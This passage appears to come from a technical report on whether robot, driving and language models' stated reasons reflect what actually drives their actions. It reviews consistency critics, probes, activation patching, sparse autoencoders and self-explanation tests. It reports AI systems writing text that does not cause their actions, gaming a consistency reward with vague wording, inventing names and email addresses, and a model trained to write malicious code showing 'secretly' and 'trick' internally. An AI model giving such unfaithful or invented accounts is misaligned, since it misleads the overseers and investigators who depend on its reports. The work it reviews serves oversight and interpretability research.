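(The paper gives 89% for the first figure, but its ten task results average 91%.)

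The check can only choose among the movements that the model proposes. On two of the new combinations, success rose from at most 2% to 4%. With the smallest training set, success on new combinations was 16% with the check and 18% without it. GPT-4o also made mistakes, particularly when one object hid another and in judging whether the gripper was touching an object.

Computation averaged 347 milliseconds per time step with ten candidates and 147 with one. But GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds to produce each answer, so a physical robot would have to wait at least that long before each step of its plan. That might be acceptable when it is packing a basket, but not when it meets a resident in a corridor.

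The experiment also gave the robot perfect foresight. The candidates ran in exact copies of the simulated world, and once GPT-4o had approved one, the software set all the copies to that candidate's final state, so the trial run served as the actual action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a physical robot could use a learned model of the world or a digital replica, but they tested neither, and either would sometimes predict the wrong outcome.

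This check gives the written step some control over the movement, unlike a check on a finished log. If somebody changed "soup" to "butter" in the step, GPT-4o would approve different candidates. But GPT-4o is given images of the scene only before and after the movement, so it could approve one that knocked something over on the way if the final images did not show the damage. It also does not check any reason for the step.

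### The five comparisons of the Pinocchio critic

Pinocchio, a learned critic built by Foutter and colleagues, checks more of the reasoning. The training reward in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) scored the quality of the reasoning, its agreement with the action and the quality of the path. Foutter and colleagues object that a text can agree with the action and still contain false or disconnected statements. They compared an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the path often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

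Their own driving model writes three things before its path: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre chosen from a fixed list (z₃). With o for the camera images and other observations and a for the path, the critic checks five pairs:

- o and z₁: does the description fit the images?
- z₁ and z₂: does the description support the justification?
- z₂ and z₃: does the justification support the manoeuvre?
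- z₃ and a: does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
- z₂ and a: does the path do what the justification says?

The last pair catches text that explains one movement, then names a manoeuvre vague enough to fit another. If R is 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for an inconsistent one, the score for the whole trace (the observations, text and path together) is

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

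A single failure makes F zero. In the corridor example, "the left is clear" would fail the first comparison, so the whole trace would fail even though the robot went left as it said it would.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a strictly faithful policy always scores 1 if the judge is perfect. By their definition, a strictly faithful policy computes each step from the previous one alone, and the path from the manoeuvre alone. A perfect judge can therefore trace everything in a step back to earlier steps, and marks all five pairs consistent. If such a judge gives a trace 0, the policy that produced it is not strictly faithful.

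The proof depends on treating "traceable to the earlier step" as the same as "consistent with it". A policy might write "A trolley blocks the right, so pass on the right," and then drive into the trolley because of that sentence. Each step came from the one before, so the text faithfully reports bad reasoning, but any judge looking for contradictions would reject it. A low score therefore means that the text is unfaithful, the reasoning is poor or the judge made a mistake.

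As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a policy can write text that is fully consistent with its actions without using that text to choose them. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tested three driving models by observing them and by intervening on their text. ORION's text agreed well with its actions but did not cause them, while Alpamayo-1.5's text agreed poorly but did affect them.

### Where the critic's labels come from

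To train the critic, Foutter and colleagues assembled 40,000 traces. A quarter were reasons that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for recorded drives, and a quarter were the driving model's output. In another quarter, the researchers replaced one part with the corresponding part from a different trace. In the rest, they had Gemini introduce a subtle contradiction. Gemini then labelled every pair in every trace, and a much smaller model learned to predict those labels.

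Four people labelled 100 of the traces for comparison with Gemini's labels. Leaving out ties, Gemini agreed with the human majority on 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. On whether the description fitted the images, one person agreed with the others only slightly more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of about 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The most doubtful labels were those for the second pair, where Gemini's average kappa with individual people was 0.385, against 0.526 between people.

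The formula for that pair compares the scene description with the justification, but Gemini's instructions were to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. The labels therefore do not test whether the justification follows from the description. A justification that mentions a pedestrian missing from the description could pass because the pedestrian is in the image.

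On 250 traces held out from training, the critic's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent pairs) ranged from 78% for the second pair to 94% for the third. These figures measure how well it reproduces Gemini's labels, including any mistakes in them.

### Training a policy to be consistent

The researchers then used the critic to train the driving model by reinforcement learning. The reward combined the negative of the average distance between the model's path and a human driver's, a term for correct formatting, and

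log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

where each c is the critic's estimated probability that a pair is consistent. Adding logarithms has much the same effect as multiplying the probabilities, so one bad pair can outweigh four good ones. If four pairs score 0.9 and the fifth 0.01, the sum is about −5.0. Five mediocre scores of 0.6 give about −2.6.

The model had trained on American driving, and Foutter and colleagues tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. They compared it with versions that started from the same point but received different rewards. One version was rewarded only for reducing path error. Another was rewarded by a general-purpose model with no special training, which compared the version's text and path with the reference for that scene. Gemini judged the consistency of all the models tested.

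| Share of traces judged consistent | Path error only | General-purpose judge | Pinocchio critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and description | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
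| Average path error | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

The critic raised the share of fully consistent traces by 18 percentage points but added about 15 centimetres of path error. The general-purpose judge produced a 14-point gain without the five-part critic, and did better on the two comparisons that depend most on the images. Pinocchio's advantage was in matching the path to the text. On American scenes, its overall lead was smaller, at 64.8% to 62.4%.

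If the five kinds of failure occurred independently, multiplying the rates in the last column would give the share of fully consistent traces:

0.692 × 0.864 × 0.973 × 0.825 × 0.711 ≈ 0.34

The two kinds of failure often occurred in the same traces. The description failed in 30.8% of traces and the match between justification and path failed in 28.9%, but a reported 61.4% of traces passed every check, so only 38.6% failed at least one. At least 21% must therefore have failed both, compared with about 9% if the two failures were independent.

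The clustering may occur because some scenes are hard, so a model that misreads them also plans badly. It could also come from the judge, because Gemini gave its verdicts on all five comparisons in a single response. After finding an invented car in the description, for example, it may have been more likely to mark the path as wrong. Asking about each pair in a separate query would help to distinguish these explanations. Until then, the five rates can't be treated as independent evidence about the model.

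### Hazards painted into the scene

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether training for consistency helped the model handle rare dangers. They took 66 of the German scenes and used Gemini to add a hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, a fallen cyclist or a vehicle coming the wrong way. The model produced text and a path for both the original and the altered picture, and Gemini judged whether the text and the path were each an appropriate response.

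The version trained with Pinocchio did best, but its text and path were consistent with each other and with the hazard in only 5 of 66 scenes (7.6%). The figure for Alpamayo-1.5 was 4.6%, or about three scenes. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes could easily be chance. None of the models had trained on AI-generated pictures, and the researchers treat the results only as a rough indication.

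When the path and the text were scored separately, Pinocchio's model changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of scenes (21), but its text correctly identified the hazard and stated a suitable response in only 18.2% (12). So in at least nine scenes, the car changed its path appropriately even though its text had missed the hazard, misplaced it or described it too vaguely to count. Some of those changes may have been accidental. If they were reactions to the hazard, the picture was influencing the path without going through the stated reasons, which the strict definition of faithfulness rules out.

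### Consistent text that decides nothing

A model could earn a reward for consistency in more than one way. It might learn to follow its text, or it might learn to predict its own path from the car's speed and route and write text to match. Vague text that fits almost any path, such as "Proceed with care given the surroundings", would also help, because Gemini was instructed to count a justification as consistent with the path if it made no specific claim about movement.

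Gemini's roles make such shortcuts harder to detect. It wrote the example reasons, labelled the critic's training data, painted the hazards, and judged both the responses to them and the final results. If it tends to accept a certain style of explanation, a model could learn that style and score well throughout. The human labels predate the policy's training, so they do not show whether people would find the trained model's text equally consistent. New human judgements of its output would be a better test.

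Editing the trained model's text would show whether the model follows it, but the hazard test changed only the pictures. Foutter and colleagues did try a training reward meant to make the path depend on the text. The reward was higher when the model gave its path a higher probability after its own reasons than after reasons for a different manoeuvre. Traces from that version were fully consistent 43.9% of the time, hardly more than with a reward based only on path error. The reward may still have made the path depend more on the text.

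Zhang and colleagues' Commit2Drive trains its path planner more directly to depend on the stated decision. The model states one of four speed decisions with a target, such as slowing to a certain speed, and a lookup table turns the decision into a code for the planner. The planner also receives camera information, so it could still work without using the code. To prevent this, the researchers took the expert's route, changed its speed to suit each of the other decisions that would be safe and legal in that scene, and trained the planner to produce the matching path for each. The scene is the same across these examples, so the planner has to use the stated decision to produce the right path.

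The say-do gap fell to 1.8% on ten simulated routes. In a separate comparison, leaving out the alternative paths during training raised the gap from 2% to 25%. When the researchers forced Commit2Drive to state a different decision, its path followed that decision at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. The researchers used the same rule for training and scoring, which favours Commit2Drive, but its paths for different decisions also ended up 8.38 metres apart on average, compared with about half a metre for MindDrive.

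This is good evidence that the stated decision controls the planned speed, but not that the stated reason does, because the planner receives "slow down" without "for the pedestrian". The car also makes a new plan before it has finished the old one, and its speed over the next three seconds differed from the stated decision 52.4% of the time. An investigator who found "slow down" in the log could be fairly sure that the car had planned to slow down at that moment, but would need the speed record to know whether it did.

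## Looking for the decision inside the network

Suppose the care robot's vision-language-action model wrote "the left is clear", and the robot then went left and hit the walking frame. The network may have failed to recognise the walking frame in the camera image. It may have recognised the frame, but this had no effect on the path. Or it may have reproduced a path from its training demonstrations that had little to do with what stood on either side. All three would leave the same text and movement in the log, but they call for different repairs, and the claim that the software did not recognise the frame would be false in the second case.

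Editing the written reasoning would show whether that reasoning influenced the path, but not what determined the path if it didn't. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that driving models planned nearly the same path whether researchers inserted reasons for braking, turning or accelerating, as long as the models had camera images or the car's recent motion. It concludes that these models produce their reasons in parallel with the path.

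To find out what the path does depend on, engineers can look at the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. A token may be a patch of the image, a word, or part of the upcoming movement. Many newer models, such as Physical Intelligence's open model π0.5, also have an action expert, a second network that takes activations from the language-model backbone as input and outputs the movement.

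### Reading a fact with a probe

A probe is a small formula that predicts a fact from activations. To build one for the walking frame, engineers could drive the robot through several hundred corridors, half of them with a frame on the left, and record the activations x at one layer. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

w · x + b

is positive when a frame is there and negative when it isn't. Finally, they try the formula on new corridors. If it is right 95% of the time, that layer contains information about the frame in a form that a weighted sum can read. The maker could then no longer say that the frame had escaped the network altogether. But the probe is the engineers' own addition, and nothing in the result shows that the rest of the network reads the same information.

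*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) used this approach on OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms. Its 66 probes, two for each of 33 layers, predicted facts such as whether one object was to the left of another and whether the gripper held something.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) shows that a model can contain information about its instruction without acting on it. In simulation, five models received correct, empty, negated and otherwise altered instructions. Probes on the late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the instruction was "do not" followed by the task, π0.5 completed the task in 96.7% of 30 episodes, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary instruction. The model apparently used the words that named the task but not the "do not". It did depend on having an instruction, since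 in one set of tasks an empty one cut its success from 92.6% to 5.8%.

A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the fact. If most training frames came from narrow corridors, the probe could be detecting the corridor's width. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with robots, a loop in which the activations influence the movement, the movement changes the scene, and the scene changes the next activations. A probe for "will pass on the left" might therefore succeed only because the robot has already begun to turn and the camera shows it. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing the probe on moments before the turn.

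### Copying values from one run into another

Activation patching tests whether the network uses what it contains. For the corridor, it would go like this:

1. The engineers run the robot with the trolley on the right, and it passes on the left.
2. They run it again without the trolley, and it drives straight on. They save the activations from this second run.
3. They repeat the first run, but at one layer they overwrite the activations with the saved ones. The later layers compute as usual.
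4. They compare the new path with the other two, then try other layers and other tokens.

If the robot now drives straight towards a trolley that its camera still shows, the path depended on something in the copied values. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) measures the size of the effect as

E = (patched − original) · (reference − original) ÷ |reference − original|²

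where each term is a path written as a list of positions. E is 0 if the patch does not move the path towards the reference and 1 if it moves the path all the way. Suppose the robot originally passes 80 centimetres to the left of the centre line, the reference path runs along the line, and the patched path passes 20 centimetres to the left. Counting only that position, E is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75.

A patch usually copies several facts at once, so finding out which one mattered takes carefully chosen pairs of runs. The paper applied patching to π0.5 and two other models, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In one example, an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The patched values come from one of three other runs, and each hypothesis about what they carry predicts a different pattern of reaches.

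| Run that supplies the values | If they carry the layout | If they carry the object's name | If they carry the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits swapped, "pick up the banana" | right | right | left |
| Fruits in place, "pick up the banana" | left | right | right |
| Fruits swapped, "pick up the apple" | right | left | right |

In the first row, both target fruits are on the left, so copying a location changes nothing, while copying the name "banana" sends the arm to the banana on the right.

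The researchers used 13 pairs of objects. Patches to the word for the object in early layers behaved as if they carried its name, and patches to early image tokens behaved as if they carried the layout. The backbone's input to the action expert behaved like a location. When the target's location changed, patching one of the 36 connections between the two networks in MolmoBot gave an E of over 0.5, and patching three neighbouring connections gave close to 0.7. Patching three connections gave a peak E of over 0.7 in π0.5 and over 0.4 in MolmoAct2. When the location stayed the same, E never exceeded 0.022 in either direction.

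These patches covered only the first moment of each task, and the researchers calculated the paths from the commands instead of having an arm carry them out. But they used the result to predict which connections the models could do without. MolmoBot retrained with only the three connections succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, against 46.9% for the original. When they adapted the released model to keep a single connection, it succeeded in 44.5% of episodes if patching had picked out that connection and 17.8% if it had not. On a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials with three of its 18 layers connected and 64 with all 18. This is stronger support than the patches alone because it covers whole tasks, including grasping and placing.

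Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then patched them into its action expert at every step of an episode with a different scene and instruction. Excluding near-ties, the robot's movements resembled the recorded task more than the requested one 99.6% of the time. They also tested a physical UR10e arm on two tasks, moving a toy and stacking blocks, patching in activations from one while the instruction asked for the other. The arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With random values of the same size, it did so in 1 of 48 trials.

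The researchers conclude that the activations hold a path in fixed coordinates rather than a concept of the task. When they moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm with inserted values still went to the old position in all 50 trials. This result is less surprising given that the values went into layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer network, the last two if the count starts at zero, so the procedure comes close to replaying a recorded movement. Without the inserted values, the arm went to the object's new position, so the camera does influence where π0.5 reaches. The experiment mainly shows that the location is already settled by those late layers.

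The figure also depends on the model and the measure. Another model, GR00T N1.5, made movements that resembled the recorded task 57.0% of the time when measured by the direction of the commands, and 6.7% by the velocity of the gripper.

### Splitting activations into features

Patching a whole layer does not identify a fact such as "frame on the left", and single numbers rarely correspond to one, because networks tend to spread each fact over many numbers and mix several facts in each. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of fixed directions u, called features:

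x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most of the α values at zero, by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at a time. The features have no meanings specified in advance, so someone has to name them afterwards.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule to name a network's features. Suppose one feature of the care robot's network is active at 200 moments, and a walking frame is within a metre on the left at 190 of them. The name "frame close on the left" then has a precision of 95%. If a frame is that close at 400 moments in all, the recall is 190 ÷ 400, or 47.5%. The rule picks the name with the highest recall among those that reach minimum levels of precision and recall. The name counts only if it passes again on new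 episodes, with a precision of at least 90%.

If a feature's name passes the test, that shows about as much as a successful probe does, which is that the feature tends to be active when the fact is true. To test whether the feature influences what the robot does, engineers steer the robot by fixing the feature at a high value. If doing this with "frame close on the left" makes the robot keep right in an empty corridor, the feature can affect the path. To find out whether it affected the path in the accident, they would have to replay that run with the feature set to zero.

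### Steering robot arms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) introduced steering to these models without an autoencoder. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the layer's output, and the researchers looked up which words that list made more likely. They picked groups of neurons by hand for concepts such as "slow" and "fast", then held those neurons' activations at a constant value while the robot ran. In ten simulated tasks with OpenVLA, the "fast" groups produced 27.73% more movement on average than the "slow" groups.

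They also tested a model called π0-FAST on a physical UR5 arm, with ten runs for each setting. Steering the "low" group of neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower than usual, but steering the "high" group made little difference. In the speed test, the arm made only the unsteered model's movements, while software calculated what the steered versions would have done. The calculated movements were smaller for "slow" and close to the baseline for "fast". Steering random neurons had little effect, so the meaning of the chosen ones probably mattered, but the only physical evidence for steering is that the arm carried the toy lower.

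Ahmed and colleagues obtained larger effects with named features in simulation. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, fixing one feature raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Fixing other features or random directions barely moved the arm. In π0.5, though, fixing the feature for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while with random features the share was 48%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions and maintain that the name is correct. The name does describe when the feature is active, but an engineer who relied on it to steer the arm would have sent the arm the wrong way. Ahmed and colleagues did not test steering on their physical robot.

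*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) combines the two steps. One formula reads a quantity from the activations, and another adds just enough to the activations to change that quantity. According to Grant and colleagues, this altered π0.5's grasp and its choice of object.

### Comparing the inside with the stated reason

Suppose the care robot writes "A trolley blocks the right, so pass on the left." The engineers find a feature named "obstacle on the right" that becomes active before the robot turns. They replay the run in a simulator with the feature set to zero and the written text held fixed, and the robot drives straight at the trolley. Setting other features of similar strength to zero does not change the path. This agrees with the robot's stated reason, since the path depended on the obstacle feature. Because the text stayed fixed, the feature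 could affect the path without acting through the sentence, so the sentence may be a faithful report even if it did not steer the robot.

Now suppose the robot writes "I moved over to give the resident room." A probe reads the resident's position accurately, and a feature named "person near" is active throughout. These results fit the robot's account, but they show only that the network contains the resident's position. When the engineers set "person near" to zero, the path moves by less than 2 centimetres, while setting "obstacle on the right" to zero again sends the robot straight on. So the path apparently does not depend on the resident's position.

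The engineers should check that conflict before they report it, because the network may store the resident's position in several places. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that in models that answer questions about images, patching only the last token left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged because the visual information was spread over the whole sequence. For the care robot, the engineers could copy in all the image activations from a run without the resident. If the path still did not change, they could be much more confident that the stated reason was false.

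*ARC* (2026) gives a reason to expect such conflicts. It examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the movement draws on each token, and found that the action expert attended mostly to the image and little to the written reasoning. The paper treats this as a diagnostic, not as proof of what the movement depended on. After training on text that linked the situation to the intended effect and the action, the expert attended considerably more to the text.

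Software can also write an account directly from the features. Ahmed and colleagues describe a gripper that closes short of a bowl. To an observer, the robot might have misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. Their software reports an "early closure decision" if the feature for closing next is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not. The inactive feature is weaker evidence than the active one, because a feature with a recall of 47.5%, for example, would be inactive more than half the time when the condition it detects was present.

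A language model then turned the record of features into a short note. For OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about matters such as grasping and holding matched the record. But the note gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a mechanical rule that used the same record. On a physical arm that placed a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, it was right in 3 of 8 cases. The notes usually misidentified the failure partly because the named concepts covered too few stages of the task.

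### Representations that a model can put into words

Even if engineers find the features that produced a movement, the robot's language model might have no way of mentioning them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, studies which internal states a language model can express. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations h at one layer would alter the final layer, then averages over a thousand texts and over all later positions:

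J = average of ∂h(final) ÷ ∂h(layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. These are the words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply". It only counted, but in the middle layers the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the answer. In the last few layers, the lens instead showed the next word of the output. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

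Gurnee and colleagues found that the model relied on these expressible representations for complicated internal reasoning, but that most of its features lay outside them. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences. They acknowledge that the lens is approximate and, in its basic form, finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

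The experiments involved language models and no robots, so they do not show that a vision-language-action model has the same division, but they do suggest a possibility worth testing. The care robot's language model might be able to express "trolley" and "left" but be unable to put into words the computation that set its distance from the wall. The robot could then give an honest-sounding answer about the distance that was not based on the actual cause. There is some reason to think the lens could work on robots. Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a language model before and after robot training, and found recognisable word patterns about equally often in both. Engineers could apply the lens to the care robot's backbone and check whether "frame" appears before the turn. Testing whether the robot would then answer correctly about the frame would require separate experiments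 on introspection.

### Artefacts, gaps and labels

A sparse autoencoder will produce features from almost any data, so some may reflect the method more than the robot. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that most features of π0.5 and OpenVLA responded only to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study averaging all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder. When they kept the tokens separate, they found many features whose names still fit on new episodes, and the same procedure found no such features in an untrained copy of OpenVLA. Two autoencoders with different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named features. This is good evidence that the features are mostly real, although nearly one in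 five depended on the starting point.

The effect of averaging also varies between models. Grant and colleagues replaced a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue. For π0.5, the success rate was 81% with separate tokens but 3% with averaged ones. For X-VLA, it rose from 51% to 80% with averaging. In π0.5, the averaged reconstruction still captured over 95% of the variation in the activations, so the small remainder included something the robot needed. An investigator should therefore test how well the robot performs with the reconstruction, as well as how closely the reconstruction matches the original activations.

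Even with a good autoencoder, the explanation will be incomplete. The patching experiments with fruit covered only the start of a task, and Ahmed and colleagues could name only concepts on their list. If "something a resident might lean on" is not on the list, no feature will get that name. Engineers can at least show how much remains unexplained. If copying a whole layer from a run without the frame gives an E of 0.9, and copying only the features named for the frame gives 0.3, the named features account for about a third of the effect.

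The person who names the features also has some control over the account. Häon and colleagues chose their groups by hand, and warn that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". A maker would obviously prefer the first label. It might also call a feature "obstructed by staff equipment" when "obstacle on the right" fits the data equally well, or leave the feature's name out of the report. Ahmed and colleagues limit this freedom by fixing the list of concepts before they look at any activations and using a formula to choose among them. Somebody still has to write the list, so an independent engineer with access to the network should be able to repeat the naming with other concepts and inspect the unnamed features.

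## What a robot's answers afterwards reveal about its decision

A nurse who asks the care robot "Why did you do that?" wants a sentence, not a table of features and activations. A language model can write that sentence in seconds, drawing on whatever input the engineers give it and what it learned in training about the reasons people usually give.

| What the language model receives | An answer it might produce | What the answer rests on |
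|---|---|---|
| The planner's log | "The left path was four seconds quicker" | The costs that the planner compared |
| A decision path, the series of rules that led to the action | "The right was blocked and the map showed the left as clear" | The rules, if the robot really used them |
| Camera images from before the turn | "There was a trolley in the way" | The scene, but not the decision |
| Only the question and a description of the robot's job | "I was giving a resident room" | General knowledge about care homes |

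Any of these answers could begin with "I", which suggests, often wrongly, that the speaker also made the decision. The narrator (the model that composes the answer) may be a separate program that starts running only when somebody asks.

### Narrators with and without the robot's records

Access to the robot's records makes a large difference, at least for simple questions. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, studied a wheelchair with a robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The robot stores the types of object it knows, the objects it has currently located and the conditions that each action requires. Suppose the user asks, "Why can't you pour into the green mug?" The software works through up to four searches, using a language model to match the user's words with the stored names:

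1. Does the robot know this type of object?
2. Is the action possible after all?
3. Has the robot located the object?
4. Does the action require a condition that the robot's records show as unmet?

The search that accounts for the problem supplies the reason, for example that the robot must grasp the thermos flask first. The language model then puts the reason into a sentence.

The researchers tried 40 situations three times each. The narrator was right every time about whether the robot had located an object. It was right in 78.8% of its answers about unmet conditions and 78.1% of its suggestions for finding a missing object. The same language model did considerably worse on all three tests when it received a camera image and a general description of the robot but none of the stored records. Some of the full system's mistakes came from odd names in the robot's database. The model sometimes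 mistook a kitchen cabinet for a bag because the cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas". A dictionary of such names raised the score on unmet conditions to 92.4%.

That score covers only 11 situations, so a different result in one would move it by nine points. One of the researchers and the language model itself marked the answers, although their verdicts agreed closely. More importantly, every question was about why the robot could not do something, which can be answered by finding the missing condition, a single entry in a table. Answering "Why did you go left?" requires comparing the chosen route with the day-room route, and Besch and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

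The stored records can also be wrong. If the narrator says the microwave is closed when it is open, the user can point out the error, and the software then corrects the record. A narrator with only the camera image might describe the microwave correctly, which would hide the error in the record.

A neural network has no such table of conditions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried to make up for this by fitting a decision tree to the observed behaviour of a simulated agent. For each action, they gave the path through the tree to a language model to explain. In one test, an "engineer" moved through a grid of rooms containing rubble. Under a rescue strategy it cleared rubble as it found it, and under a search strategy it explored every room first. In some positions, both strategies led to the same next step.

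The researchers examined 20 of these ambiguous positions for each strategy. When the agent was searching, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of cases with the decision path. It never did so when it received examples of the agent's observations and actions instead, or no information about the agent's behaviour, and assumed that the agent was following the rescue strategy. When the agent was following that strategy, the narrators without a decision path were right in 60% and 70% of cases. A narrator with no information about the decision can therefore seem fairly reliable while the robot does what people expect, but investigators are more likely to need an explanation when it has done something else.

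The decision path did not come from the agent's internal records either. A tree can predict an agent's movements without using the agent's reasons, as the rule lists in the fairwashing experiments showed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the path is not guaranteed to match the agent's reasoning.

They also tested the explanations on 29 people. Participants predicted the agent's next action far better from explanations based on its decision path than from examples of its behaviour, but they did not significantly prefer the decision-path explanations. In interviews, some recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy and still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent.

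### Invented details

*Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that researchers were preparing to use in a public-transport vehicle. The robot's remote human operator could not type fast enough to answer unexpected questions, so the team tried a language model and gave it background on the robot's role in their experiment. When they asked why the robot was in the vehicle, the model consistently made up details about the experiment. When they asked who the researchers were, it gave names and email addresses for people who did not exist, with affiliations that a passenger would have found believable. It also gave research questions without being asked for them.

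The researchers instructed the model not to invent details about the experiment. But the model was meant to handle questions they had not foreseen, and they could not write an instruction for each one. In the end, the operator typed the answers, and passengers had to wait.

This is an anecdote from testing, so it gives no rate of error. The researchers spotted the inventions because they knew their own identities. An invented reason for a movement is harder to catch, since nobody present may know the real one. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark false statements in the explanations, the marks had no significant relation to where the false statements were. Zhang and colleagues also found that giving the narrator examples of the agent's behaviour sometimes produced more false statements than giving it nothing.

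Engineers could block some made-up details by automatically rejecting any name, time or measurement that does not appear in the robot's records. This would have stopped the false email addresses, but not an invented explanation such as "I was giving the resident room", which can be checked only if the robot also records its purposes.

### Does a model know its own decisions better than an outsider?

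A model that explains its own decision might have information that no observer has. An early way to test this was to ask a model for a claim about itself and check whether its behaviour agreed. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had models classify a text and then edit it so that they would give the opposite answer. The researchers presented the edited text in a new session, and the explanation passed if the model gave the opposite answer. They also had models list or black out the words that an answer depended on, and checked whether the models could still answer without them.

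The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. With the largest Llama 2 model, the edits worked for film reviews but not for the other three tasks, while lists of important words worked for two of those three but not for film reviews. These models are now old, but the test would still suit the care robot. Engineers could ask it what change to the corridor would have made it turn right, then make that change in a simulator. Madsen and colleagues point out that passing doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model that imitates people well enough, both when it classifies and when it explains, could pass by describing what a person would do.

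To separate self-knowledge from good guessing, researchers need to compare the model with an outsider. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this by swapping explanations. Applied to the corridor, their test would have these steps:

1. The robot's model goes left and explains why.
2. An unrelated model that would also have gone left in that scene explains its choice.
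3. A third model, the predictor, forecasts what the robot will do in a slightly different corridor. It makes one forecast without an explanation, one with the robot's and one with the outsider's.
4. The engineers run the robot in the new corridor and check the forecasts.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

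Suppose the predictor is right in 70 of 100 corridors without an explanation and 79 with the robot's explanation. Its errors fall from 30 to 21, a gain of 30%. If it is right in 78 with the outsider's explanation, the gain is about 27%, so the robot's self-knowledge adds roughly 3 percentage points.

The real experiment involved no robots. Each question had two possible answers and came from one of seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The researchers paired these questions with 7,000 similar ones that differed in one or two facts. All 18 models they tested gave explanations that helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. When the researchers swapped explanations, they used the three best models from each family and took the substitutes from other families.

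| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from an outsider's | Outsider's gain as a share of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than those from other models, even stronger ones, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This is good evidence of some self-knowledge, but explanations from a model with no access to the decision gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, which suggests that self-knowledge contributes little.

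The source of the advantage is uncertain. Most of these models write reasoning before they answer and can draw on it when they explain. The Gemma models do not, yet they still had an advantage, though the smallest. In a summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that the models may have learned facts about their own habits during training. A care robot could have learned that it usually takes the quicker path, and give that as its reason even when it chose a path for a different reason.

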